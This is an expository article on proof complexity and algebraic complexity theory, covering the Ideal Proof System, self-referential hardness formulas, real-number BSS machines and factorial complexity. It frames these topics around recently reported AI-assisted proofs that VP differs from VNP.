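In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as a polynomial-time program that checks proofs. Every tautology must have a proof that the program accepts, and no other formula may have one. They showed that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies. If such a system exists, its proofs are the short certificates needed to put the set of tautologies in NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, some polynomial-time program can check short certificates that a formula is a tautology, and that program is a proof system with short proofs. Separating NP from coNP therefore requires a superpolynomial lower bound on proof size for every proof system. Researchers have started with weak systems and tried to move to stronger ones.

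In a Frege system, the kind that logic textbooks use, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". Extended Frege also allows a new variable to abbreviate a longer formula. Abbreviations can contain earlier abbreviations, so a short line can stand for an exponentially long formula. *AC0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove…* (Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret, 2025) compares the main systems by what a line may contain.

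| System | A line of a proof | Superpolynomial lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | An OR of variables and negated variables | Haken, 1985 |
| AC⁰-Frege | A constant-depth circuit | Ajtai, 1988 |
| AC⁰[p]-Frege | A constant-depth circuit that can also count modulo a prime p | Open |
| Frege | A Boolean formula | Open |
| Extended Frege | In effect, a Boolean circuit | Open |

Haken and Ajtai both used the pigeonhole principle, by which n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Razborov and Smolensky proved lower bounds on AC⁰[p] circuits in 1987, but nobody has turned their method into a lower bound on AC⁰[p] proofs.

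### The Ideal Proof System

Joshua Grochow and Toniann Pitassi introduced the Ideal Proof System (IPS), in which a refutation is a single algebraic circuit. It applies to formulas that are an AND of clauses, where a clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. Take the unsatisfiable formula

(x OR y) AND (NOT x) AND (NOT y).

Each clause becomes a polynomial that is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. Here these polynomials are (1 − x)(1 − y), x and y. The refutation has an extra variable for each clause, say u, v and w, and one possible choice is

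C = u + v + (1 − x)·w.

A refutation has to meet two conditions. Setting the extra variables to 0 must give the zero polynomial, which is clearly the case here. Replacing them with the clause polynomials must give the constant 1, and indeed

(1 − x)(1 − y) + x + (1 − x)y = 1.

If some values of x and y satisfied all three clauses, the clause polynomials would all be 0 at those values, and C would have to equal both 0 and 1.

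IPS refutations may also use the polynomials x² − x, which are 0 on bits. The example doesn't need them, but other cases do. The equation x + 1 = 0 has the solution −1 but no solution among bits, and the identity

½(x² − x) − ½(x − 2)(x + 1) = 1

refutes it in every characteristic except 2.

The size of a refutation is the number of gates in the circuit. A program can check a refutation quickly by using random numbers to test two polynomial identities. Hakoniemi, Limaye and Tzameret (2026) point out in *Hard CNF Instances for Ideal Proof Systems* that IPS may therefore not be a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense, which requires a deterministic polynomial-time check. The new deterministic test based on permanents is too slow to meet this requirement.

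Grochow and Pitassi showed that IPS can simulate extended Frege with at most a polynomial increase in size, so a formula with no short refutation in IPS has none in extended Frege either.

### From long proofs to hard polynomials

Grochow and Pitassi also proved that if some family of unsatisfiable Boolean formulas has no polynomial-size IPS refutations, then VP ≠ VNP. Their proof builds a refutation out of the formula's truth table. For two variables, multiplying out (x + (1 − x))·(y + (1 − y)) gives

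1 = (1 − x)(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + x(1 − y) + xy.

Each product equals 1 at exactly one choice of values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that choice makes some clause false, and the clause's polynomial divides the product. In the example, we group (1 − x)(1 − y) under the clause "x OR y". We group x(1 − y) and xy, which add up to x, under "NOT x", and the remaining product, (1 − x)y, under "NOT y". This grouping gives the refutation C above.

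With n variables there are 2^n products, so this refutation can be very large. But it is a sum, over all 0/1 assignments, of polynomials that are easy to compute, so it belongs to VNP. If VP were equal to VNP, the refutation would have a small circuit, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short IPS refutation. So if some family of unsatisfiable formulas has no short IPS refutations, VP and VNP are different.

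As with Bürgisser's theorem, the harder statement implies the one that now has a proof, so the November theorems do not show that any formula needs long refutations. A formula can have many refutations, and the one from the truth table might be hard to compute while another is easy.

The theorem did, however, explain why IPS lower bounds were so hard to prove. Santhanam and Tzameret (2024) write in *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas* that anyone who believes VP ≠ VNP is hard to prove must believe the same of IPS lower bounds for Boolean formulas. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP remove this obstacle for superpolynomial bounds. An exponential bound would still be at least as hard to prove as a new result about the permanent, because by the same argument it would imply a lower bound for the permanent far above those proved in November.

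### Formulas about their own difficulty

In work first presented in 2021, Santhanam and Tzameret found a partial converse to Grochow and Pitassi's theorem. For every odd prime p, they constructed explicit formulas that lack polynomial-size IPS refutations over the field with p elements if and only if VP ≠ VNP over that field.

Let K_m be a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when the m × m permanent has an algebraic circuit of size r, where r is a fixed power of m. K_m has variables that describe a circuit and clauses that require every coefficient of the circuit's polynomial to match the permanent's. There are exponentially many coefficients, so K_m is exponentially long in m. Let R_m be a formula that is satisfiable exactly when K_m has an IPS refutation of size t, where t is a fixed power of the length of K_m. The variables of R_m describe the refutation. The theorem is that, with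 suitable powers, VP ≠ VNP holds exactly when R_m has no polynomial-size refutations for infinitely many m.

One half of the theorem follows from earlier results. Suppose R_m has no short refutations for infinitely many m. If R_m is unsatisfiable for all large m, then Grochow and Pitassi's theorem gives VP ≠ VNP. Otherwise, R_m is satisfiable for infinitely many m, and for those m the formula K_m has a refutation. K_m is therefore unsatisfiable, and the m × m permanent has no circuit of size r.

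The other half is an argument by diagonalization. The ideal formula would be true exactly when it has no short proof, but Lu and colleagues explain that this is impossible because the formula would have to contain a description of itself and would be longer than its own length. Santhanam and Tzameret avoid this by relating each formula to a smaller one of the same kind. Assume that VP ≠ VNP but that R_m has a short refutation for every large m.

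1. Since VP ≠ VNP, the formula K_m is unsatisfiable. Its truth-table refutation is in VNP, so it is a projection of a k × k permanent. The size k is six times the total number of variables and clauses in K_m.
2. If the k × k permanent had a small circuit, that circuit would therefore yield a short refutation of K_m. Santhanam and Tzameret show that IPS itself has a short derivation of this step, which leads from K_k to R_m.
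3. By assumption, R_m has a short refutation. Adding it to the end of the derivation gives a short refutation of K_k.
4. So R_k is satisfiable, and a satisfiable formula has no refutation at all. But the assumption was that R_k has a short one, which is a contradiction.

Here k is exponential in m, and the length of K_k is exponential in k. This rapid growth does not weaken the argument, because a refutation counts as short or long only relative to the formula it refutes.

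### What the formulas yield now

Until November, the theorem was an equivalence between two unproved statements. The November theorems cover all the relevant fields, so it now follows unconditionally that, for infinitely many m, R_m has no polynomial-size IPS refutations.

This is a meaningful lower bound for a very strong proof system only if the formulas are unsatisfiable, because no sound system can refute a satisfiable formula. Santhanam and Tzameret say that their formulas may be satisfiable, and Hakoniemi and colleagues still listed the question as open in May 2026. VP ≠ VNP does not answer it. The November theorems establish that K_m is unsatisfiable for all large m, but whether R_m is satisfiable depends on how long the refutations of K_m have to be. For each m where R_m has no short refutation, either R_m is satisfiable, or it is unsatisfiable and all its refutations are long.

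| | If K_m has no short IPS refutation | If K_m has a short IPS refutation |
|---|---|---|
| K_m | Unsatisfiable and hard to refute | Unsatisfiable and easy to refute |
| R_m | Unsatisfiable and hard to refute | Satisfiable, so it has no refutation |
| Lower bound for IPS | Yes, from both formulas | None from either formula |

If the left-hand column holds for infinitely many m, IPS has a superpolynomial lower bound for explicit Boolean formulas. K_m alone would then be enough, because it is now known to be unsatisfiable. A lower bound for extended Frege would still require some further work. Santhanam and Tzameret limit the degree of a refutation to a polynomial in its size, but simulating extended Frege can produce exponential degree because its lines are in effect circuits. NP ≠ coNP would not follow either, since other proof systems might still have short proofs of every tautology.

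A conjecture supports the left-hand column. Alexander Razborov conjectured that, under standard assumptions about circuits, Frege has no short proofs of superpolynomial circuit lower bounds for any Boolean function. Santhanam and Tzameret formulate the algebraic analogue, that IPS has no short proofs of superpolynomial algebraic circuit lower bounds for any polynomial. If the analogue is right, K_m is hard to refute and R_m is unsatisfiable.

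The November proofs make the conjecture easier to test, because there is now an argument for VP ≠ VNP to examine. The lower bounds of Limaye, Srinivasan, Tavenas and Forbes for constant-depth circuits have already been examined this way. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* shows that they can be proved in VNC², a logical theory whose arguments use only concepts that NC² circuits can compute. They therefore have short proofs in a Frege system whose lines are NC² circuits. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a rank argument for one case, as the constant-depth proofs do, and a diagonalization for the other. If both parts can be carried out in a similarly weak theory, K_m may well have short refutations, which is the case in the right-hand column.

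The Lean proofs do not decide this, because Lean's logic is far stronger than extended Frege. A Lean proof that covers all m gives little information about how long an extended Frege refutation of K_m must be for each m. K_m is certainly easy to refute in a strong enough system. Santhanam and Tzameret remark that any circuit lower bound becomes easy to prove if it is added to the system as an axiom.

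The gap between the two possibilities is also limited, because K_m has quasipolynomial refutations in either case. If K_m has length N, then m is at most a power of log N, and one can describe a circuit of size r with a list of field elements whose length is about a fixed power of m. Going through every such circuit refutes K_m in about 2^((log N)^c) steps, for some constant c. It remains open whether polynomial refutations exist, but even if they don't, these formulas would not give an exponential lower bound for IPS.

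### The constant-depth version

Lu and colleagues had already proved an unconditional result of this type for AC⁰[p]-Frege in 2025. Their formulas have the same two layers but limit the depth of the circuits and refutations. The inner formula is satisfiable if the permanent has polynomial-size circuits of depth d, and the outer formula is satisfiable if the inner one has a polynomial-size refutation of depth d′. They prove that for every prime p and every depth d there is a d′ such that, for infinitely many sizes, the outer formula has no polynomial-size IPS refutations of any constant depth. Their proof relies on a superpolynomial lower bound for constant-depth circuits, which was known before 2026. Constant-depth IPS over the field with p elements can simulate AC⁰[p]-Frege, so these outer formulas have no polynomial-size AC⁰[p]-Frege refutations either.

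Again, nobody knows whether the formulas are unsatisfiable, but Lu and colleagues give some evidence that they are, partly from linear algebra. The identity matrix with m rows is not a sum of fewer than m rank-1 matrices, and a similar principle holds for tensors, the higher-dimensional analogues of matrices. If the outer formulas were satisfiable, the negation of this tensor principle would have short constant-depth refutations. That seems unlikely, because the usual proofs of such facts rely on determinants, which have no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth.

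Weaker statements of the same kind have been fully proved. For any given polynomial, Polynomial Calculus with Resolution over the field with two elements has no polynomial-size proof that the polynomial lacks small algebraic circuits. This algebraic system, which is roughly IPS at depth 2, therefore cannot efficiently prove a result like VP ≠ VNP, but it is much weaker than IPS.

Lu and colleagues also show that results like theirs are a necessary step. If any family of unsatisfiable Boolean formulas is hard for constant-depth IPS, then their two-layer formulas cannot have short refutations in that system. The same holds for many other kinds of algebraic circuit. The November theorems supply this step for unrestricted IPS, but it is not enough to prove a lower bound.

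### Lower bounds for restricted refutations

Researchers have also proved ordinary lower bounds for IPS when the refutation must be a restricted kind of circuit. Most of these bounds concern equations such as x₁ + … + xₙ + 1 = 0, which has no 0/1 solution but is not a translation of a Boolean formula. A refutation multiplies the left-hand side by some polynomial g and adds multiples of the polynomials xᵢ² − xᵢ to get 1. The added terms are zero on 0/1 inputs, so g must equal 1/(x₁ + … + xₙ + 1) on those inputs. For n = 1, the refutation of x + 1 = 0 above has g = 1 − x/2, which is 1 at x = 0 and 1/2 at x = 1.

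A functional lower bound for these values therefore gives a lower bound for refutations. Forbes, Shpilka, Tzameret and Wigderson introduced this method and another based on the multiples of a hard polynomial. The values depend only on how many of the variables are 1, so in characteristic 0 a general circuit can compute them from the sum of the variables. So this particular equation can yield bounds only for restricted circuits. The November theorems don't help with this method because they are not functional lower bounds.

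Hakoniemi and colleagues proved the first lower bound of this kind on refutations of Boolean formulas. The refutations consist of read-once oblivious algebraic branching programs (roABPs). An roABP multiplies a sequence of matrices, one for each variable in a fixed order, and the entries of each matrix are polynomials in that variable alone. These programs have a deterministic polynomial-time identity test, so the refutations form a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense. The lower bound is exponential, 2^(n^Ω(1)), over any field and for any order of the variables.

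The proof uses an unsatisfiable formula of the form A(x, z) AND B(y, z), where x, y and z are groups of variables. For any fixed values of z, at least one of A and B is unsatisfiable. Suppose the formula has a refutation of width w that reads the x variables first. Cutting each roABP after the last x variable splits it into a sum of at most w products, each with one factor that contains only x. Multiplying these factors by the clause polynomials of A gives a small collection of polynomials in x, some of which are available only for certain values of z. A is unsatisfiable if the constant 1 is a linear combination of the polynomials available for the given z, and otherwise B is unsatisfiable.

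A short refutation therefore yields a small span program, which computes a function by testing whether certain vectors combine to give a target vector. Hakoniemi and colleagues choose the formula so that the span program is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 in z never changes the output from 1 to 0. They also choose it so that the function is already known to require monotone span programs of exponential size. Finally, they modify the formula to make it hard for every order of the variables. This type of method, called feasible interpolation, is unlikely to work for Frege. Lu and colleagues cite cryptographic evidence that it fails even for AC⁰-Frege.

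Constant-depth refutations over finite fields look like a more direct way to make progress on AC⁰[p]-Frege. Elbaz, Govindasamy and colleagues (2025) showed that any superpolynomial lower bound for these refutations, even for refuting a purely algebraic equation, would lead to a lower bound for refuting Boolean formulas, and so to one for AC⁰[p]-Frege. *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits* (2026) suggests trying constant-depth refutations that must also respect the symmetries of the problem. The strongest existing constant-depth bounds apply only to refutations in which each variable appears to low powers, and the translation by Elbaz and colleagues does not work under that restriction.

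## Consequences for computing with integers and real numbers

Algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also compare numbers and use the result to choose its next step. Blum, Shub and Smale introduced a model between the two, the BSS machine, in *On a Theory of Computation and Complexity over the Real Numbers* (1989). A BSS machine stores real numbers exactly, and each arithmetic operation or comparison counts as one step, however many digits the numbers have. For these machines, the hardness of the permanent does separate two classes of yes-or-no problems.

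### Machines that handle real numbers exactly

P_ℝ is the class of yes-or-no problems about lists of n real numbers that a BSS machine can solve in polynomially many steps. Koiran and Perifel define it in *VPSPACE and a Transfer Theorem over the Reals* using algebraic circuits with an extra kind of gate, which outputs 1 if its input is at most 0 and 0 otherwise. The circuits must have polynomial size and may use a fixed list of real constants, and an ordinary polynomial-time program must be able to generate them.

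NP_ℝ is the class of problems for which a BSS machine can check a proposed solution made of real numbers. The standard complete problem asks whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. The root √2 of x² − 2 has infinitely many digits, but a BSS machine can check it with one multiplication and one subtraction.

PAR_ℝ, or parallel polynomial time, allows circuits of exponential size if their depth is polynomial and a program with polynomial memory can generate them. It is the real-number analogue of PSPACE, the class of Boolean problems solvable with polynomial memory. Every problem in P_ℝ is in NP_ℝ, and every problem in NP_ℝ is in PAR_ℝ. The second inclusion is much harder to prove than its Boolean counterpart, because a machine cannot try infinitely many real-valued candidates one by one.

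### The separation of NP_ℝ from PAR_ℝ

In November 2026 the GitHub user samueleverett01 posted *bss-permanent-separations*, a repository containing a mostly AI-written proof, formalized in Lean, that NP_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ. The repository also separates PAR_ℝ from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy over the reals. Its description gives the method as "via the permanent" but does not name a lower bound. Anthropic's bound is enough to separate NP_ℝ from PAR_ℝ, as the argument below shows.

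Earlier separations, such as the one in *P_ℝ ≠ NC_ℝ* (1993), could use degree. NC_ℝ circuits have depth at most a fixed power of log n, and a circuit of depth D computes only polynomials of degree at most 2^D. Deciding whether y = x^(2^n) requires testing a polynomial of degree at least 2^n, which takes depth n but only about n steps. Degree cannot separate P_ℝ from PAR_ℝ in this way because machines of both kinds can reach exponential degree, so that separation needs a lower bound on size.

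A suitable problem is to decide whether a real number y is the permanent of a real n × n matrix A. It is in PAR_ℝ, because adding the n! products in pairs takes depth only about n log n. Suppose it were also in NP_ℝ, so that a polynomial-time machine could check that y is the permanent of A with the help of some real numbers z.

1. The machine has finitely many possible sequences of test results. One accepting sequence must therefore work for every A in some small region. Along it, the machine only adds and multiplies, and its tests become polynomial inequalities. Extra variables turn these into equations. For example, f ≤ 0 holds exactly when f + s² = 0 for some real s. Adding the squares of all the equations gives one polynomial G(A, y, z), where z now includes the extra variables. G has a small circuit. For each A in the region G has a zero, and at every such zero y is the permanent of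 A.
2. Add to G a small multiple ε of the squared distance between (y, z) and some fixed point, and minimize the sum over y and z. As ε shrinks, the minimum moves towards a zero of G, so its y-coordinate tends to the permanent. For almost every choice of the fixed point, the equations for the minimum are non-degenerate, so Newton's method can solve them.
3. Start Newton's method from the solution at one typical matrix A₀, and keep only terms of degree at most n in the entries of A − A₀. This takes polynomially many additions and multiplications. The result is a polynomial whose y-coordinate has coefficients as close to the permanent's as we like, if ε is small enough.
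4. The permanent would therefore have polynomial-size border circuits, and Anthropic's theorem rules these out.

If G is (y − p)² and the fixed point is a, the minimum of (y − p)² + ε(y − a)² is at y = (p + εa)/(1 + ε), which tends to p as ε tends to 0. G always has a double zero, where Newton's method would have to divide by zero without the term ε(y − a)². This term is also why the argument uses the border version of the bound, since a lower bound for exact circuits alone would not contradict step 3.

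### Why P_ℝ versus NP_ℝ remains open

Since P_ℝ is contained in NP_ℝ, the separation also gives P_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ. It does not give P_ℝ ≠ NP_ℝ, because P_ℝ and NP_ℝ could be equal and still lie strictly inside PAR_ℝ. Separating them would require a problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Checking a permanent is not such a problem, since by the argument above it is hard even with a real-number certificate.

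The corresponding Boolean statements, P ≠ PSPACE and NP ≠ PSPACE, are still open too. If the inputs are bits and the machines have no special real constants, NP_ℝ becomes ∃ℝ and PAR_ℝ becomes PSPACE. A typical problem in ∃ℝ is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations with integer coefficients has a real solution. In October, *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) placed ∃ℝ in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. The first level is PP, and a program at each further level may use answers to problems in the level below. Nobody has shown that the counting hierarchy is smaller than PSPACE, so ∃ℝ could still equal PSPACE.

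The problem that separates the complexity classes over the reals is much easier when the inputs are bits. Deciding whether a 0/1 matrix has permanent y means checking one exact count, which is in PP. The lower bound depends on a BSS machine having to handle every real matrix in a region, where reading a few digits of each entry is not enough.

### Koiran and Perifel's transfer theorem

Koiran and Perifel connected P_ℝ and PAR_ℝ to the difficulty of evaluating polynomials. Their class VPSPACE consists, roughly, of polynomial families whose coefficients a program can compute in polynomial memory. In the uniform, constant-free version, the polynomials have integer coefficients and polynomially many variables, and their degrees and coefficient lengths are at most exponential. A single program with polynomial memory must output any requested bit of any coefficient.

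Resultants are one example. The resultant of n + 1 homogeneous equations in n + 1 complex variables is a polynomial in their coefficients that is zero exactly when the equations have a nonzero common solution. For the two equations ax + by = 0 and cx + dy = 0, it is ad − bc. For larger systems of quadratic or higher degree, it is a quotient of determinants of exponentially large matrices. These determinants are in VPSPACE because circuits of polynomial depth can compute them.

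By the theorem, P_ℝ = PAR_ℝ if every family in uniform, constant-free VPSPACE has polynomial-size constant-free circuits that a polynomial-time program can generate. A PAR_ℝ circuit may test exponentially many polynomials, which is too many for a polynomial-time machine. But for n variables, at most 2^poly(n) combinations of their signs can occur. By a combinatorial lemma of Grigoriev, the machine can multiply a well-chosen subset of the polynomials and use the sign of the product to rule out a large fraction of the remaining combinations. Polynomially many such products determine all the signs. The products are in VPSPACE, so by assumption the machine can evaluate them in polynomial time.

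Any proof of P_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ, including one that goes through NP_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ, therefore also proves that some VPSPACE family is hard to evaluate. Koiran and Perifel called proving such hardness "a very challenging lower bound problem", though presumably easier than proving the permanent hard. The permanent is in VPSPACE because its coefficients are all 0 or 1 and a program can easily determine each one. The November theorems therefore solve that problem and make the transfer theorem's assumption false. Since the transfer theorem then implies nothing about whether P_ℝ and PAR_ℝ differ, separating them needs an argument like the one with Newton's method.

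The same paper shows why none of this reaches PSPACE. Assuming GRH, the non-uniform version of the assumption, that all VPSPACE families have polynomial-size circuits, is equivalent to two equalities together:

VP = VNP and P/poly = PSPACE/poly.

If VPSPACE is hard to evaluate, at least one of these equalities must be false. The first is false, so the second could still be true.

### Fournier and Koiran's theorems

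In 1998, Hervé Fournier and Pascal Koiran found that some lower bounds are not easier to prove over the reals. The real knapsack problem, for example, is to decide whether some of n given real numbers add up to exactly 1. They proved that a superpolynomial lower bound on algebraic circuits for this problem would imply P ≠ PSPACE. In 2000 they considered machines that can add, subtract and compare real numbers but not multiply them. If these machines use only rational constants, their versions of P and NP are equal exactly when the ordinary classes P and NP are equal.

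The proofs replace the real input with a rational one. A machine without multiplication can only compare weighted sums of its inputs. In the knapsack problem, the 2^n possible sums divide the space of inputs into regions, and all points in a region have the same answer. Fournier and Koiran showed how to find the region that contains the input with polynomially many comparisons, using an ordinary NP problem to choose each one. The machine can then pick a rational point with short coordinates in that region. This point can be written in bits, so a fast program for NP would solve the problem from there.

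NP_ℝ ≠ PAR_ℝ does not satisfy the hypotheses of either theorem. The machines in the 2000 theorem cannot multiply, so they could not decide whether y is the permanent of A even with unlimited time, because the pairs (A, y) that satisfy this equation form a curved surface rather than a region with flat sides. The 1998 result applies to lower bounds for circuits with multiplication, but only for problems, such as knapsack, that can be expressed without multiplication. The new separation concerns a problem outside NP_ℝ, so it gives no lower bound for knapsack, which is in NP_ℝ because the choice of numbers is a short certificate.

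A similar theorem for machines with multiplication, showing that P = PSPACE implies P_ℝ = PAR_ℝ, would combine with the new separation to prove P ≠ PSPACE. The method of Fournier and Koiran does not extend to these machines, because a region with curved sides need not contain a short rational point. For example, the only solution of (x₁ − 2)² + (x₂ − x₁²)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁²)² = 0 has last coordinate 2^(2^(n−1)).

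### Building integers from the number 1

Constant-free circuits also lead to questions about single integers. Let τ(n) be the smallest number of additions, subtractions and multiplications needed to compute the integer n from 1, where intermediate results can be reused. For example, the sequence 2, 3, 9, 11, 121, 120 computes 5! in six operations, one fewer than computing 2, 3, 4 and 5 and multiplying them.

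Some enormous numbers can be computed in few operations. One addition followed by k squarings gives 2^(2^k), so τ of this number is at most k + 1. No sequence of operations can grow faster, so τ(n) is always at least about log log n. Any positive integer n can be built from its binary digits by doubling and adding 1, which takes at most about 2 log₂ n operations. Carlos Gustavo Moreira showed in 1997 that about log n / log log n operations are always enough. Most integers need about that many, because there are too few shorter sequences of operations to produce them all.

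A sequence of integers is easy to compute if the number of operations needed for its nth member is at most a fixed power of log n. *Algebraic Hardness versus Randomness in Low Characteristic* (2020) records a folklore conjecture that the factorials are not easy to compute. If it is true, the middle binomial coefficients are not easy either, because factorials can be built from them by repeated halving. For instance, 8! = 70·(4!)², where 70 is the number of ways to choose 4 things from 8.

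If factorials were easy to compute, factoring would also be easy for non-uniform circuits. To factor N, such a circuit would compute the remainder of m! modulo N, and then the greatest common divisor of that remainder and N. This divisor is greater than 1 exactly when N has a prime factor of at most m. For N = 91, the remainder of 6! is 83, and the greatest common divisor of 83 and 91 is 1. The remainder of 7! is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 91 is 7. A binary search over m finds the smallest prime factor in about log N rounds.

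### From hard integers to a hard permanent

In 2004, Koiran proved that if the integer parts of 2^n·ln 2 are hard to compute, then the permanent has no polynomial-size constant-free circuits. He also proved a weaker result for factorials: if they are hard to compute, then either the permanent has no such circuits or P ≠ PSPACE. In 2007, Bürgisser removed the second alternative by proving that if the factorials are hard to compute, then the permanent has no such circuits.

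Bürgisser's proof assumes the opposite, that the permanent has such circuits, and computes n! with few arithmetic operations. Because the permanent can express any count, the whole counting hierarchy then has polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Finding the ith binary digit of n!, given n and i, is a problem in that hierarchy, so a Boolean circuit of size polynomial in log n can do it.

The remaining step is to combine the roughly n log n binary digits of n!. When a position i is written in binary, 2^i is the product of 2^(2^j) over all j for which the jth digit of i is 1. Replacing each 2^(2^j) with a variable x_j turns n! into a sum of products of variables, with one product for each position where n! has the digit 1. For 4! = 24 = 2³ + 2⁴, this polynomial is x₀x₁ + x₂, and with x₀ = 2, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 16 it gives 8 + 16 = 24. In general, the polynomial is a sum over all 0/1 values of the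 digits of i, as in the definition of VNP. By assumption it has a small circuit, and the values of the variables can be computed by repeated squaring.

### Why the conjectures about integers remain open

Bürgisser proved that if factorials are hard to build with arithmetic operations, then the permanent is hard to compute. The permanent is now known to be hard, but this does not show that factorials are. Small circuits for the permanent would have given one way to build factorials with few operations, but there may be others. Some numbers, such as 2^(2^k), are easy to build whether or not the permanent is hard.

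The November lower bounds also cannot apply to τ directly, because they are for circuits that can use any constant in the field without computing it. Such a circuit needs no operations to produce n!, since n! is a constant. The bounds measure the difficulty of combining many variables, but there are no variables in the computations that τ measures, which produce a single number. A lower bound for factorials would have to use the restriction to the constant 1 in an essential way.

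Shub and Smale proved in 1995 that a stronger conjecture about factorials would imply P_ℂ ≠ NP_ℂ, the version of P ≠ NP for machines that compute with complex numbers and can test only whether two numbers are equal. The conjecture is that the factorials remain hard to compute even when each may be multiplied by any nonzero integer. They considered the problem of deciding whether a complex number x is an integer from 1 to 2^k. This problem is in NP_ℂ because the binary digits of x − 1 are a short certificate.

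*Lower bounds for some decision problems over C* shows that, for a polynomial f in one variable, deciding whether f(x) = 0 takes at least as many steps as evaluating some nonzero multiple of f. A machine that decides this answers "no" on almost all inputs after the same sequence of tests. Any root of f has to depart from this sequence, so some polynomial tested along the way is zero at that root. A fast machine for this problem would therefore give a small circuit for a nonzero multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 2^k). After removing the machine's constants, one can set x to a suitable integer and obtain a nonzero multiple of (2^k)!, because (2^k)! divides every product of 2^k consecutive integers. The conjecture is that not every (2^k)! has a nonzero multiple that can be computed in so few steps.

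This argument does not work for P_ℝ and NP_ℝ. A machine over the reals can compare numbers by size, so it can use binary search to check in about k steps whether x is one of the integers from 1 to 2^k.

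## How the proofs work and whether the method reaches Boolean circuits

The November theorems imply little about Boolean circuits, but the method used to prove them might still apply to such circuits. Both proofs end with a diagonalization, a technique that complexity theorists have used since the 1960s but that has never been enough on its own to separate P from NP.

### Diagonalization

Diagonalizing means building something that differs from every item on a list by making it disagree with each item in a different place. For a list of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, flipping the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on gives a new sequence. It is not on the list because it differs from the tenth sequence, for instance, in the tenth digit.

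In complexity theory the list often consists of programs. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on its own text for n³ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. No program that always finishes within n² steps can solve the same problem as D, because the two give opposite answers when the input is that program's own text. So some problems can be solved in about n⁴ steps but not in n² steps. This argument does not give a problem in NP that lies outside P. To differ from every polynomial-time program, D would have to run each of them to the end, and no fixed power of n is enough time for that.

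Ravi Kannan diagonalized against Boolean circuits in 1982. There are roughly 2^(s log s) circuits of size s. If we write down answers for somewhat more than s log s inputs, there are more possible patterns of answers than circuits, so some pattern matches no circuit of size s. When s = n^k, we can define the first such pattern in alphabetical order with a few alternations of "there is" and "for every", so the problem built from it is in the polynomial hierarchy. For every fixed k, the hierarchy therefore contains a problem that needs more than n^k gates. But the problem changes with k, and each one may still have circuits of polynomial size, such as n^(k+2).

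Algebraic circuits over an infinite field need a different count, because varying the constants gives infinitely many circuits of each size. If we treat the constants as unknowns, a circuit with s of them produces at most an s-dimensional set of polynomials, so it misses most of a space of polynomials with more than s coefficients.

### Why the proofs need compression

A proof of VP ≠ VNP by diagonalization would naturally start by assuming that the k × k permanent has circuits of size k^c, for some fixed c. It would then build a polynomial D that no circuit of size s computes. If D is a projection of the k × k permanent, then by assumption D has a circuit of size k^c, which is a contradiction if k^c is less than s.

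The contradiction requires k^c to be less than s, but k tends to be far too large. With c = 3 and s = 1,000,000, k would have to be less than 100. But describing one circuit with a million gates takes about 40 million bits, because the description has to list the two inputs of every gate. If D is defined as a sum over all such descriptions, it turns into a permanent with k well above s, so k^c is also above s and there is no contradiction.

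A successful proof therefore has to replace circuits of size s with something much shorter. Aaronson writes that both proofs use "some sort of highly nontrivial" compression or shortening before diagonalizing, which is presumably how they achieve this. The assumption being refuted can help, since small circuits for the permanent would make every sum over 0/1 assignments easy to compute, including sums that range over circuits.

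### The two cases in Anthropic's proof

Fortnow describes Anthropic's argument in more detail on the blog Computational Complexity. A variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum splits the argument into two cases, one using rank and the other diagonalization.

Volker Strassen developed the theory of the asymptotic spectrum in the 1980s to study matrix multiplication. It applies to objects that can be added, by placing them side by side, and multiplied, given a rule for when one object can be converted into another. Strassen used it to study when a product of N copies of an object b can be converted into a product of N copies of an object a, with a loss that becomes negligible as N grows. He proved that this is possible unless some numerical measure is larger for a than for b. The measure's values must add when objects are added, multiply when objects are multiplied, and never increase in a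 conversion.

For matrices, the only measure of this kind is the rank, the number of linearly independent rows. Multiplying a 2 × 2 identity matrix by other matrices on the left and right never gives a 3 × 3 identity matrix, because multiplication cannot raise the rank from 2 to 3. Taking the tensor product of N copies of each matrix does not help, since the ranks are then 2^N and 3^N. Tensors have further measures, and nobody has a complete list of them.

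Rank can prove lower bounds for polynomials too. The coefficients of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ form a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. This table is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which has rank 2. A product of one polynomial in the x variables and one in the y variables gives a table of rank at most 1, so writing x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ as a sum of such products takes at least two.

Strassen's theorem suits a proof by two cases. If some rank-like measure is larger for the permanent than small circuits allow, the lower bound follows immediately. If no such measure exists, the theorem gives an efficient conversion of the kind a compression step could use before the diagonalization. This is the most likely way that Fortnow's and Aaronson's descriptions fit together, although neither of them states the connection.

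The proof does not have to determine which case holds. Kannan's theorem on Boolean circuits already used a similar split into cases. If SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, then SAT is a hard problem in NP, and so in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If SAT does have them, the Karp–Lipton theorem collapses the hierarchy to its second level, which must then contain Kannan's diagonal problem. Either way, for each fixed k, the second level contains a problem that needs more than n^k gates. The problem may depend on k, so the theorem does not show that any single problem needs more than polynomially many gates.

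### How the two proofs differ

Aaronson's first impression was that the two papers use similar techniques. In the Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) also finds some shared ideas but notes differences at key steps. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, describes two separate routes. Fortnow's account of the asymptotic spectrum covers only Anthropic's paper.

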